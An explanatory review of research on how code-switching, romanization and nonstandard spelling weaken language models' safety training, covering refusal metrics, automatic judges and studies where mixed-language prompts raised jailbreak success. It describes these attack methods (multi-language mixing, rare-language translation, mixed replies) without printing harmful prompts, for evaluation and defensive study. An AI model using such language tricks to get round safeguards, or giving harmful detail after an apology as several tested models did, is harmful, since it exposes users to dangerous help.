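# Code-switching, transliteration and nonstandard scripts as gaps in the safety training of language models

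## What safety training covers and how people actually write

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, decline many harmful requests because their developers train them to. This *safety training* comes after the model has learned language from an enormous body of text, and uses a much smaller set of examples of requests that the model should refuse or redirect. The best-known public sets of these examples are in English with standard spelling.

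Many people write differently. Here is one harmless question in five *written forms*, that is, five ways of writing the same message:

| Written form | The question |
| --- | --- |
| English | What should I cook for dinner tonight? |
| Hindi script | आज रात के खाने में क्या बनाऊँ? |
| Romanized Hindi | aaj raat ke khane mein kya banaun? |
| Hinglish | aaj dinner mein kya banaun? |
| English slang | wat 2 cook 4 dinner 2nite |

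Romanized Hindi is Hindi written in Latin letters instead of Devanagari. Hinglish mixes English words into Hindi sentences. Linguists call the use of two or more languages in one conversation code-switching, and they call it code-mixing when it happens within a single sentence, as in Hinglish. *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era*, a survey by Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues (2026), notes that many researchers use the two terms interchangeably.

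A Hindi speaker with a phone may use any of the five forms in a day. If a model declines a harmful request and gives a worried person sensible advice in English, will it do the same in the other four?

### How a model learns to refuse

Training begins with *pretraining*, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it better predicts the next piece of text from the web, books and code. This text includes forum slang, song lyrics transliterated into Latin letters and many misspellings. After pretraining, a model can continue almost any text but has little tendency to refuse requests.

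Safety training usually uses two methods. In refusal fine-tuning, developers collect harmful requests, pair each with a good reply (a refusal or a safer answer), and train the model to make that reply more probable. In preference training, the model produces several answers to a request, and a person or another AI system marks the best one. Developers then either train a second model to predict these marks and use its scores as a reward, or train the original model directly on the marked answers. Both methods use particular requests written in particular ways, and how well the training generalizes to other requests has to be tested.

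Li, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, measured how much of the refusing comes from this later stage. At each step a model gives every possible next word a score. They took the scores for the first word of the reply and computed

gap = (highest score of any refusal opening, such as "Sorry") − (highest score of any compliant opening, such as "Sure").

A positive gap means that the reply is heading towards a refusal. On 50 harmful test requests, three openly available models averaged between +1.6 and +2.6 after pretraining alone, and between +9.0 and +15.7 in the versions that their developers had trained further. So the strong tendency to refuse comes from later training. The comparison can't separate the effect of safety training from that of other training after pretraining, such as learning to follow instructions. The first word is also an imperfect guide to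 the whole answer. Across four models, the gap predicted actual refusal with an area under the ROC curve of 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Many services also use a *guard model*, a separate classifier that labels prompts as safe or unsafe before the main model answers, or labels responses before the user sees them. A guard model is often much smaller than the model it protects, and its training data has gaps of its own. If it handles romanized Telugu badly, it will miss harmful messages in that form and may also flag harmless ones (*over-refusal*).

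### From characters to tokens

A model doesn't take in letters, and what it does take in depends on the written form more than a reader would guess.

A *script* is a set of characters for writing, such as Latin, Devanagari or Arabic. One language can use several scripts, and several languages can share one. Unicode, the standard that computers use for text, gives each character a number called a *code point*. The Latin letter k is U+006B, and the Devanagari letter for the same sound, क, is U+0915. The Hindi word for "what" in the question above has three code points when written as *kya*. Written as क्या, it has four: the consonant k, a mark that removes the vowel k would otherwise carry, the consonant y, and a sign for a long a. UTF-8, the usual storage format, uses one byte for a basic Latin letter and three for a Devanagari code point, so the word takes 3 bytes in Latin script and 12 in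 Devanagari. The two spellings share no code points, and nothing in the encoding marks them as the same word.

A *tokenizer* then cuts the text into *tokens*, the units that the model reads, which are often parts of words. Most tokenizers use some version of byte-pair encoding. It starts from single characters or bytes, finds the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, merges that pair into a new unit, and repeats. Suppose that the sample contains only "cook" six times, "book" three times and "moon" twice:

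| Step | Most frequent pair | Count | "cook" is now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | | | c, o, o, k |
| Merge 1 | o + o | 11 | c, oo, k |
| Merge 2 | oo + k | 9 | c, ook |
| Merge 3 | c + ook | 6 | cook |

The tokenizer saves this list of merges and applies them in order to any new text. It encodes "cook" as one token, "book" as two (b, ook) and the playful spelling "cooook" as three (c, oo, ook). The sample had no Devanagari, so no merges apply to the Hindi word क्या, and a tokenizer that starts from bytes leaves it as 12 tokens.

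Real tokenizers learn from far more text and make many thousands of merges, but they work the same way. Common strings become whole tokens, and rare ones stay split into smaller pieces. *Token fragmentation* occurs when a word splits into more and smaller tokens than its standard spelling would. *The Invisible Gap* (Sharma, Meesala and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which tokenizers built mainly on English text needed up to 15 times as many tokens for the same content in some other languages. Romanization avoids the byte problem but has no fixed spelling, so *kya* may also be written *kia* or *kyaa*. Gupta and colleagues say this variation complicates tokenization.

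### Mismatched generalization and its rivals

The main hypothesis about why safe behaviour might not carry over from one written form to another is older than most of the evidence on everyday languages. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) called it *mismatched generalization*. Pretraining uses a larger and more varied body of text than safety training does, so a model picks up abilities that safety training never covered. According to the hypothesis, the danger lies in written forms in which the model can understand a request but has not learned to refuse a harmful one.

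Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, both now long superseded, mostly with artificial disguises that no one uses in everyday writing. They could not inspect the training data, so they presented their explanation of the cause as an inference. Developers had claimed that safety training generalizes from one language to another, and the results made Wei and colleagues cautious about how far such claims hold. They also argued that making models bigger would not help by itself and might make the problem worse, since a bigger model learns more forms of text from pretraining while the safety data stay narrow.

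Li and colleagues scanned 30,000 examples from three public safety datasets for deliberately altered spellings and found none. Their detector caught heavy alterations almost every time but often missed light ones, and the datasets are stand-ins for the private data that companies use. The scan also did not look for romanized or code-mixed text, so it doesn't show how much Hinglish a typical safety dataset contains.

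Pretraining may also cover these forms poorly. In *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions*, a review of 327 studies, Sheth, Sinha and colleagues (2025) attribute the weak performance of multilingual models on mixed text mainly to its poor representation in pretraining data. The hypothesized mismatch can arise only in forms that pretraining covered well enough. Romanized Hindi, which is plentiful online, meets that condition better than romanized Kannada.

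The simplest rival explanation is that the model doesn't understand the form. *Evaluating Cross-lingual Knowledge Consistency in Code-Mixed vis-a-vis Indian Languages using IndicKLAR*, by Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues, starts from the finding that models often fail in a lower-resourced language on questions they answer reliably in English. Models can also have trouble writing in a requested form. Sharma and colleagues asked four models to produce romanized text in Hindi, Telugu and Kannada. The open model Qwen3.5-35B returned English in 16.2% of its Kannada answers, and Gemini 2.5-flash used native script in 16.9% of its Telugu answers, while GPT-5.5 made almost no errors of either kind. If poor understanding is the main cause, many answers that look unsafe will be muddled or off topic, and the remedy is better language ability. Whether the model understood the request (its *comprehension*)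 therefore needs to be measured separately. Wei and colleagues already had a separate "unclear" label for such cases.

Another rival explanation is tokenization. Models may refuse partly in response to certain familiar tokens, which unusual spellings and rare scripts break up. If so, risk should rise with the degree of fragmentation, even in forms of writing that the safety data cover. Li and colleagues combine this account with the mismatch hypothesis. They argue that fragmentation weakens the refusal signal, and that training never repaired the weakness because it contained no fragmented requests. They reject the idea that unfamiliar tokens weaken refusal regardless of safety training, because models have hardly any refusal signal to disrupt before that training. This argument establishes where the signal comes from but is weaker evidence of why it breaks. It also rests on small models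 of 4 to 8 billion parameters and on altered English, which is quite different from Hindi as people type it.

The last alternative explanation is that the measurements are misleading. Safety studies usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of harmful test requests that a judge, normally an automatic one, counts as answered unsafely. In a study by Sharma and colleagues, an automatic similarity measure put GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 within 0.004 of each other on romanized text, but native speakers rated them 1.43 points apart on a 12-point scale. One answer got 10.4 out of 12 from a language model acting as judge and 3 from the native reader. The study had one reader per language and 72 answers, which the researchers picked partly because they looked like failures, and it rated quality, not safety. Still, a judge that scores romanized Telugu wrongly for fluency will presumably also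 score it wrongly for harm, and the error could make a safety gap look larger or smaller than it is.

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same model, and the main one may vary by written form. Kannada in Latin letters could be mostly a comprehension problem while Hinglish is mostly a mismatch.

### How common these forms are

How much these gaps matter depends on how often people write in these forms. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people who mainly use a language other than English now make up over half of ChatGPT's active users, with Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic the most common of those languages. But OpenAI assigns each user the one language that most of their messages are in, so someone who alternates between Hindi and English is counted under only one of them.

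Mixing is harder to count. *Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs* (2025) assumes that most people are multilingual and that most multilinguals code-switch. The worldwide estimates behind such statements are unreliable; the 43% share of bilinguals that Sheth and colleagues cite comes partly from a language-tutoring company. Counts on social media vary with the sample and method. *A Survey of Code-switched Speech and Language Processing* (2019) cites an older estimate that about 3.5% of tweets were code-switched. In *MMT* (2023), a dataset of Indian tweets, human annotators labelled 11.45% of the tweets as code-mixed, and Hinglish was the second most frequent language in the sample. Twitter's software had labelled most of the Hinglish as either English or Hindi. Anyone who relies on automatic language labels to measure use or check what a training set contains will therefore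 undercount mixed text.

Romanization is common in India. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) report that more than four in five Hindi messages to one maternal-health service were in Latin letters. *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects* (2026) surveyed people who know Arabizi (Arabic in Latin letters) and found that its use differed by country. Use had generally fallen since the respondents began texting, though a few in most countries had increased theirs.

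People may also write differently to a chatbot than to each other. In *Beyond Bilingual*, Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026) had 42 university students in Curaçao and Aruba, where many people use Dutch, English, Spanish and the local creole, Papiamentu/o, hold two five-minute conversations with a chatbot. The students changed language between turns but rarely within a message, and English dominated. Papiamentu/o and Spanish together made up 15% of messages in the conversation about university life and 24% in the one about local food and culture. This is the best evidence against the idea that users constantly mix languages with machines, though the study was short and covered only students in university settings where English is prevalent. Bush and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people avoided languages that they expected a system to handle badly. People may use these languages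 less with chatbots partly because the chatbots support them poorly, in which case use would rise as models improve.

Developers have begun to test models on code-switched text, at least for capabilities. India is ChatGPT's second-largest market, and OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a test of 2,278 questions on Indian culture in English, Hindi, Hinglish and nine other languages. The test includes Hinglish because code-switching is so common in conversation. It measures knowledge and reasoning, so a good score doesn't show whether a model refuses the same requests in Hinglish that it refuses in English.

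### Misuse, and harm without an attacker

People could exploit these gaps to misuse models. Gupta and colleagues report that testers have got past safeguards with code-mixed prompts. Developers have to cover every written form, because a person who wants harmful help needs only one that works.

Most people who write in these forms mean no harm, though, and the gap affects them too. They may get dangerous advice or a refusal where an English speaker would not. Khullar and colleagues measured something close to this by having models sort 3,153 real WhatsApp messages from pregnant women, mothers and caregivers into emergency, non-emergency and insufficient information. One message, "8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye", asks what one should and should not do in the eighth month, and spells the word for "what" in two ways. GPT-4o described it as a general inquiry in its explanation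 but labeled it insufficient information. It correctly sorted a similar question in Marathi script.

Averaged over the four best models, correct sorting of non-emergencies fell from 83.4% in native script to 67.4% in romanized text. The models recognized about two thirds of emergencies in either script (66.8% in native script and 65.4% in romanized text), but when they missed a romanized one they were more likely to call it unclear and less likely to call it harmless. Because different people wrote the native and romanized messages, Khullar and colleagues also had GPT-4o put 453 existing health prompts into both scripts. Romanized text still scored 5.4 points lower on average on a combined accuracy measure. They extrapolate that the gap could cause nearly 2 million extra sorting errors at this one organization. The four models came out in 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The people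 affected were asking about their pregnancies and babies in their everyday spelling, and were not trying to evade safeguards.

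## Telling a safety failure from a failure to understand

Suppose researchers send a model 100 harmful requests in romanized Hindi. The model refuses 30, gives harmful help on 30, and misunderstands the other 40, so its replies to those are irrelevant. The researchers could report an attack success rate of 30% if they count only harmful help, or 70% if they count every reply that isn't a refusal.

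### Measures and formulas

The formulas below for refusal, attack success, harmful content, comprehension and the safety gap come from *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026), a study of Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. The other two formulas are the usual ratios.

| Measure | Formula |
| --- | --- |
| Refusal rate | refused requests ÷ all harmful requests |
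| Attack success rate | harmful answers ÷ all harmful requests |
| Harmful content rate | harmful answers ÷ (all harmful requests − refused requests) |
| Comprehension rate | understood requests ÷ all harmful requests |
| Response relevance | answers that address the request ÷ all answers |
| Over-refusal rate | refused harmless requests ÷ all harmless requests |
| Cross-lingual safety gap | attack success rate in the tested language − attack success rate in English |

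A test made up only of harmful requests can't measure over-refusal, and a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on it.

Annotators can't observe comprehension directly, so they infer it from the answer, mostly from its relevance. *Code-Switching Red-Teaming* (Yoo, Yang and Lee, 2024) gives no credit for comprehension when the answer is unrelated to the request, addresses a misreading of it, or only repeats it or remarks on the language. This works badly for refusals, because "Sorry, I can't help with that" doesn't show whether the model understood anything. Anyanwu and colleagues report a comprehension rate of only 0.50 and a refusal rate of 0.47 for GPT-4o mini on English requests. The model can surely understand more than half of a set of plain English requests, so its comprehension rate is probably low because many of its refusals were too brief to show understanding.

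A refusal can also follow a misreading. In one Telugu test, a model garbled a pupil's name and school and then declined to answer because it had no access to private information.

### One answer, several labels

Yoo and colleagues scored refusal and attack success independently. If an answer opens with an apology and goes on to give unsafe detail, it counts towards both. On 315 harmful requests in English, GPT-4o had a refusal rate of 99.2% and an attack success rate of 13.7%. The two add up to about 113%, so at least 13% of the answers must have counted as both. Someone who saw only the refusal rate would have thought the model almost perfectly safe. (The judge was GPT-4o too, so it was marking its own answers.)

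Other researchers label the same kind of answer differently. In a joint test, government AI safety institutes did not count an answer as a refusal if the model complied at any point (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Refusal rates from these two projects therefore can't be compared, even for the same model.

A muddled answer fits neither label, because it isn't a refusal and can't help anyone do harm. In the institutes' test, one model gave an answer that the annotators called incomprehensible when asked in Telugu about a named person's parentage. The institutes added an "N.A." label partway through for edge cases like this.

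### How the definition can reverse a comparison

In an English version of the same invented test of 100 requests, the model understands every request, refuses 60 and gives harmful help on the other 40.

| What counts as attack success | Romanized Hindi | English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every answer that is not a refusal | 70 ÷ 100 = 70% | 40 ÷ 100 = 40% |
| Only harmful answers | 30 ÷ 100 = 30% | 40 ÷ 100 = 40% |
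| Only harmful answers, with misunderstood requests left out | 30 ÷ 60 = 50% | 40 ÷ 100 = 40% |

The three rows describe the same model behaviour, but romanized Hindi looks much more dangerous than English if every non-refusal counts as a failure, safer if only harmful answers count, and somewhat more dangerous once misunderstood requests are left out.

The share of all requests that get harmful answers measures how much harmful help the model gives now. The share of understood requests that get harmful answers better indicates whether safety training carries over to another written form, and gives some warning of what may happen when a later model reads that form better. Counting every non-refusal as a safety failure is hard to defend for forms the model reads poorly, because it counts nonsensical answers as harmful.

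Leaving out misunderstood requests can bias a comparison. The requests that a model understands in a language it handles poorly may be the short, blunt ones, which may also be the easiest to recognize as harmful. A fairer comparison would use only requests that the model understood in both forms. The sample can also become too small. Anyanwu and colleagues report an attack success rate of 0.01 for Qwen3-32B in Yoruba, which would make it the safest of their six models in that language, but its comprehension rate was 0.08. With about 120 scored answers per model and language, that leaves roughly ten understood requests, too few to judge how safe the model is in Yoruba.

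### Safety by failure

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, use the term *safety-by-failure* for a model that looks safe because it never understood the harmful request. They tested three open models that accept both text and images. Two of them, PALO and Parrot, build on existing models and add languages late, through training on multilingual instructions. The third, Qwen3-VL, starts from a strongly multilingual language model and uses multilingual data at several stages.

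Malik and colleagues put 1,680 harmful questions into 12 languages, including English, and sent each one as text with a plain black image. PALO and Parrot gave unsafe answers to between 24% and 33% of the questions in English, Spanish, French and Chinese. PALO's rate fell to 6% in Bengali and 4% in Urdu, but the model rarely refused in these languages. Instead it described scenes that were not in the image, repeated filler text or wandered off the subject. The judge, GPT-4.1 Nano, had instructions to mark gibberish as safe. That is reasonable for measuring whether an answer could hurt someone, but it means that the unsafe rate falls as the model's grasp of a language gets worse.

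For Qwen3-VL, the order of the languages was reversed. Its unsafe rate was lowest in English (3%) and highest in Hindi (13%) and Bengali (16%). It gave unsafe answers in Bengali more than twice as often as PALO did, even though it is much better at Bengali and was safer overall.

Malik and colleagues conclude that late, shallow language training produced the illusion of safety in PALO and Parrot, and that Qwen3-VL shows genuine safety across languages. Their case for the illusion is good, but their case for genuine safety is weaker because they inferred comprehension from refusal rates and sample answers instead of scoring it. Qwen3-VL also differs from the other two models in more than when its developers added languages. When the harmful text was inside the image, Qwen3-VL refused between 4% and 21% of the time, depending on the languages used, and answered unsafely between 5% and 16% of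 the time. At least 63% of its answers were therefore neither refusals nor unsafe. Some were presumably sensible and harmless, but without a comprehension score we can't tell how many were irrelevant.

### What automatic judges miss

All of these rates also depend on whether GPT-4.1 Nano can recognize harm in Bengali or Urdu. Researchers use such judges because human raters are slow and expensive, and speakers of some languages are hard to recruit. But a judge can be weak in the same languages as the model it judges.

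Among these sources, the joint exercise that Vij and colleagues describe tests this problem best. Institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and *jailbreaking* (attempts to make a model break its rules), but some languages got only part of it. A third model labelled each answer as acceptable or unacceptable, and as a refusal or not. Human annotators then reviewed the answers, and their labels overruled the third model's.

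The judge and the annotators disagreed in more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages. The rate was highest in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%), followed by Mandarin (10.6%). The Japanese team published the full counts for 400 answers from each model, without saying which model was which:

| Label | Model 1, judge | Model 1, annotators | Model 2, judge | Model 2, annotators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
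| Refused | 67 | 152 | 150 | 224 |
| Acceptable, not a refusal | 292 | 167 | 239 | 146 |
| Unacceptable | 41 | 81 | 11 | 30 |

The annotators also found every answer that the judge called unacceptable to be unacceptable. But the judge caught only about half of Model 1's unacceptable answers and about a third of Model 2's, and it missed more than half of Model 1's refusals. Depending on who labels the answers and what counts as a success, the "attack success rate" for Model 1's 400 answers could be 10% (unacceptable according to the judge), 20% (unacceptable according to the annotators), 62% (everything the annotators did not call a refusal) or 83% (everything the judge did not call a refusal). The last two are especially misleading here because some of the prompts were harmless and deserved an answer.

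The most common reason the judge and the human annotator disagreed was that an answer began with a warning but then gave harmful content. The judge often treated the warning as enough. For instance, when asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair, one model explained what such a test needs and recommended legal advice. The judge called this acceptable, but the human annotator did not, because the tone and detail seemed to endorse the idea.

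Refusals took different forms in different languages. In Farsi they often explained first and refused later, or only implied the refusal by offering a legal alternative, and the judge missed them unless they came at the start. In Kiswahili the judge failed to recognize a refusal that opened with the Kiswahili for "Sorry, I can't", but overall it labelled more answers as refusals than the annotators did. It also marked some safe answers as unsafe. A researcher therefore can't correct for a judge's errors by assuming that it errs in the same direction in every language.

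The annotators' labels have weaknesses too. Several languages had only one annotator, and the Japanese annotators could see the judge's verdicts and the models' names, which may have biased them towards agreeing with the judge. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and some changed their minds on a second reading.

Researchers often work around a judge's weak languages with *back-translation*, in which a machine translates the answer into English for the judge to read. But translation can correct errors that the judge needs to see. When annotators tried to translate the incomprehensible Telugu answer into English, the result was a mostly grammatical, though strange, biography of a film star. A judge that read only the English would see a fluent answer about a named person. The translation system may also fail to understand romanized or mixed text.

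Back-translation is safer as a check on the requests. Malik and colleagues translated each question from English, had models translate it back, compared the result with the original, and left the final choice to proficient speakers. This can catch changes of meaning that would spoil a comparison. In the institutes' Malay test, for example, a request to "forge" handwriting had become a more innocent request to "copy" it, and the answer changed accordingly. But back-translation can't catch differences in law between countries. The Canadian annotator of the Cantonese test pointed out that the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has expired in Canada, so a request for the text may be harmless there even if it breaks the rules elsewhere.

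### Safeguards in ten languages

Based on the annotators' labels, an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Every language scored within roughly 10 to 15 points of English. Jailbreaking was the weakest category, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili the share of acceptable answers fell to around 50% for at least one of the models. On privacy, though, English scored lower than other languages. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the differences between English and other languages to real differences in the answers, and the rest to annotators judging similar answers differently.

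The annotators also came across an answer that passed as acceptable only because the model had misunderstood the prompt. The model had been told to avoid topics such as space travel, and was then asked in French to decode a scrambled question about the first crewed moon landing. It wrongly decoded this as a question about the world's largest country. The Telugu annotator thought that models not properly tested in Telugu should usually say they don't understand it, but found that they very rarely did.

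A judge can also miss the harm in a wrong answer. In English, a model advised a user whose neighbour was making unlicensed firearms to avoid direct contact and tell the authorities. In Farsi, it advised talking to the neighbour, and the judge accepted the answer. One of the models was also more likely to refuse harmless questions about intellectual property in Farsi than in English.

The institutes mostly tested each language in a single run, and the models are now old because the work ended around February 2025. Most prompts were translations into standard writing. The Farsi annotator noted that the test used formal Farsi, while people may chat with a model in informal Farsi, which is substantially different. The exercise is therefore good evidence about judges but much weaker evidence about how models handle everyday spelling, romanization or language mixing.

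### Questions to ask of any figure

- What counted as a success: any answer that wasn't a refusal, or only a harmful one? Did an apology followed by harmful detail count as a refusal?
- What is the percentage a share of? All requests, the ones the model didn't refuse, or the ones it understood?
- Did anyone measure comprehension, and how did they treat gibberish and very short refusals?
- Who judged the answers, in which language, and how often did speakers of that language agree?
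- Were the requests really the same in each written form, and did speakers check them?
- How often did the model refuse harmless requests in the same form?

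## Prompts that mix languages

Bilingual people mix languages in regular patterns. In most mixed sentences, one language is the *host*, which supplies the word order and the small grammatical words, and the speaker inserts words or phrases from a second, *embedded* language. (Linguists usually call the host the matrix language.) In the Hinglish question "aaj dinner mein kya banaun?" the host is Hindi. The verb comes last, and "mein", which means roughly "in", follows its noun, as Hindi grammar requires. The only English word is "dinner". People also switch languages between sentences, and then each sentence follows the grammar of its own language.

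In 1980 the linguist Shana Poplack proposed two limits on switching languages within a sentence, which Gupta and colleagues summarize. The *equivalence constraint* allows a switch only where both languages use the same word order. English and Spanish both place the article before the noun, so a bilingual speaker can say "I bought a coche rojo" for "I bought a red car". "I bought a red coche" breaks the rule because it switches between adjective and noun, and Spanish usually puts the adjective second. The *free morpheme constraint* forbids a switch between a root and an ending that can't stand alone, as in "cookiendo", an English verb with the Spanish equivalent of "-ing". Linguists have recorded exceptions to both constraints, so they are better treated as strong tendencies than as laws.

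### What counts as code-switching

| Message | What the writer did |
| --- | --- |
| ¿Qué cocino esta noche? | Translated the whole question into Spanish |
| Shall we have sushi tonight? | Used a borrowed word |
| aaj raat ke khane mein kya banaun? | Romanized a Hindi question |
| I'm starving. ¿Qué cocino esta noche? | Switched between sentences |
| आज डिनर में क्या बनाऊँ? | Mixed English into Hindi, in Hindi script |
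| aaj dinner mein kya banaun? | Mixed English into Hindi, and romanized it |

Romanization is a choice of script, not a form of code-switching. A writer can do either without the other, though Hinglish speakers often do both at once. A model that fails on romanized Hinglish may be failing because of the mixing, the script or both.

Single words are hard to classify as code-mixing or borrowing. Someone who asks for sushi isn't switching into Japanese, because people who know no Japanese use the word too. "I left my Schlüssel at work" is code-mixing with English as the host, since only someone who knows German would call their keys that. A Hinglish question containing "dinner" falls in between, because plenty of Hindi speakers who know little English use the word, and a linguist could reasonably call it a borrowing. The classification depends on who uses the word, so it can't be decided from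 the text alone. For a safety test, an English prompt with one foreign noun mainly checks whether the model knows that noun. How much this matters depends on whether the noun carries the harmful part of the request.

At the other extreme, a sentence such as "What should I kochen para 晚饭 ce soir?" asks what to cook for dinner tonight in English, German, Spanish, Chinese and French. It fits the definition because it uses two or more languages in one sentence, but it has no clear host language after the third word, and no community talks like this. Gupta and colleagues call such text "hyper-mixed" and treat it as synthetic material for stress-testing safety. Much of the early evidence on code-switching and safety comes from such text.

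### Ten languages in one sentence

Yoo and colleagues built their 2024 test, Code-Switching Red-Teaming, from MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful English requests with human translations into nine other languages. For each request, they gave GPT-4o all ten versions and asked it to write one sentence that switched among them. The sentences contained 7.83 languages on average. English made up 20.9% of the tokens and each of the other languages between 7.5% and 10.4%, so the sentences rarely had a main language. The instructions to GPT-4o defined code-switching as consistent with the grammar of each language, which is hardly possible with so many in one sentence. Yoo and colleagues did not filter or correct the output because they considered code-switched text inherently incomplete. Poplack's constraints suggest that this is not true, at least of the code-switching people actually do.

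They ran the prompts on ten models in May and June 2024. Six of them appear in the main comparison (all figures are percentages):

| Model | Attack success, English | Attack success, mixed | Refusal, English | Refusal, mixed | Comprehension, English | Comprehension, mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.4 | 29.5 | 98.8 | 52.7 | 94.2 | 65.4 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 26.0 | 99.2 | 54.2 | 89.1 | 67.2 |
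| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.3 | 3.2 | 99.0 | 67.0 | 95.4 | 80.3 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 16.3 | 33.6 | 96.5 | 45.1 | 97.2 | 78.1 |
| Qwen 1.5 (7B) | 20.5 | 46.7 | 94.4 | 52.1 | 90.2 | 85.1 |
| Mistral (7B) | 18.1 | 43.2 | 96.9 | 53.9 | 91.1 | 70.2 |

GPT-4o refused 45 points less often on mixed prompts, but its attack success rate rose by only 12 points. At least a fifth of its answers must have been neither refusals nor harmful, and it probably misread the prompt in many of these cases.

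Poor comprehension doesn't explain the rise in harmful answers. Assuming the models understood every request they answered harmfully, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to about 15% of the English requests it understood and about 39% of the mixed-text ones. For Mistral, the shares were about 20% and 62%. Misunderstanding therefore hid part of the safety gap in these models.

Claude 3 Sonnet did far better than the other models in both conditions. Yoo and colleagues suspect this is partly because Claude 3 may have seen the requests in training, since those in MultiJail come mainly from a public dataset that Anthropic, Claude's developer, had released. If they are right, the low rate isn't evidence that Claude's safety training would carry over to unfamiliar requests.

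The paper's headline claim, that code-switching achieved "46.7% more attacks" than English prompts, doesn't match its table. Averaged over the six models, attack success was 14.2% in English and 30.4% in mixed text, so the rate more than doubled. The smallest relative increase for any one model was 91%. Yoo and colleagues don't show how they calculated the 46.7%, but it may be Qwen 1.5's attack success rate on mixed prompts (46.74%), mistaken for an increase. Other researchers repeat the figure, including Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*. The claim understates the relative increase, but a reader who takes it as a rise of 46.7 percentage points would greatly overestimate the effect.

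### More languages, or rarer ones?

These prompts may succeed because of the languages they contain rather than because the languages are mixed. Models have less text to learn from in six of the ten languages than in English or Chinese (somewhat less in Arabic, Korean and Thai, and much less in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese), and the vocabulary of those six could be causing the trouble. Yoo and colleagues' comparison partly supports this explanation. When they sent the same requests entirely in Javanese, average attack success across the six models was 26.0%, so translation into one poorly supported language produced nearly three quarters of the increase that came from mixing ten. Comprehension was lower in Javanese (63%) than in mixed text (74%), so mixing also left the models with more requests they could act on.

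Some of the remaining effect came from the wording of the human translations, which used slang and indirect expressions. When Yoo and colleagues replaced them with more formal translations by GPT-4o, attack success on mixed prompts fell from 43.2% to 35.3% for Mistral and from 26.0% to 23.5% for GPT-4o. Comprehension rose or stayed the same for every model. All six models still did worse on mixed text than on English.

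To separate the effect of the number of languages from that of their rarity, Yoo and colleagues translated 315 requests into every combination of two, four, six, eight or ten languages. They tried the resulting prompts, about 161,000 from 511 combinations, on GPT-4o and Llama 3 (8B). Attack success rose with the number of languages and, among the six-language mixes, with the share of poorly supported languages. Even prompts that mixed only two languages succeeded more often than prompts in one language, which Yoo and colleagues take as a sign that ordinary bilingual writing is affected. But 36 of the 45 pairs contain no English, and many of those, such as Korean with Swahili, are mixed by few people, so the average over all pairs is weak evidence about Chinese–English prompts.

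Song, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Blending*, came to a different conclusion about numbers. They replaced the words of 120 harmful questions with translations into randomly chosen languages from a set, and told the models to reply in the same mix. They then translated the replies back into English and counted those that Perspective, an automatic toxicity classifier, flagged as unsafe. These are the percentages for GPT-4o with three growing sets of languages:

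| Languages in the mix | Set that starts with English and Chinese | Set that starts with Dutch and French | Set that starts with Vietnamese and Thai |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4.2 | 12.5 | 23.1 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 20.8 | 27.0 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 18.3 | 24.1 |
| 5 | 9.2 | 24.2 | 19.6 |
| 6 | 6.8 | 20.3 | 20.7 |

Song and colleagues say that rates tend to peak at around four languages, though GPT-4o's peak is at three, four or five depending on the set. They think larger mixes become hard to understand. GPT-3.5, for example, sometimes tried to translate the question into English instead of answering it. Song and colleagues also kept only mixed questions whose back-translation stayed close in meaning to the original, which removes more garbled questions as languages are added. Yoo and colleagues used no such filter. They also had GPT-4o write whole sentences instead of swapping words, so the two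 sets of prompts differ in too many ways to say which finding would hold in general.

The English–Chinese pair is the most natural mix in the table and had the smallest effect. The classifier flagged 4.2% of GPT-4o's replies to the mix as unsafe, against 0% for English alone and 3.3% for Chinese alone. With 120 questions, that is five unsafe replies to the mix and four to Chinese alone. GPT-3.5 was much weaker, with 30% of its replies flagged for the mix and under 3% for either language alone.

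Rarity mattered here too. Four-language mixes of well-supported languages got unsafe replies from GPT-4o 13% to 20% of the time, and mixes of the least supported languages 26% to 34%. But GPT-4o had single-digit rates in every individual language in the study, including the rare ones, so vocabulary alone can't account for the results. The instruction to reply in a mixture is a better candidate, because Song and colleagues found that the mixed question and the mixed reply both contributed. Llama 3 (8B) ignored the instruction and answered only in English, so its results give a rough idea of the effect of mixed questions alone. Its rate was 12% to 14% on mixed questions and 2% to 4% in single languages. However, a toxicity classifier is a crude measure and can easily miss harmful advice given in polite language.

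Song and colleagues also measured the models' uncertainty about the first token of the reply, using the entropy

H = −Σ p(x) log p(x),

where p(x) is the probability of each possible first token. H is low when the model strongly favours one opening and high when it spreads its bets. On mixed prompts it was well above the single-language level even when the reply was safe. They read this as low confidence, which could lead to unsafe output. Some of the rise may be trivial, though: a model that has to reply in four languages can open a refusal with any of four words for "sorry", and this raises H without making it any less likely to refuse.

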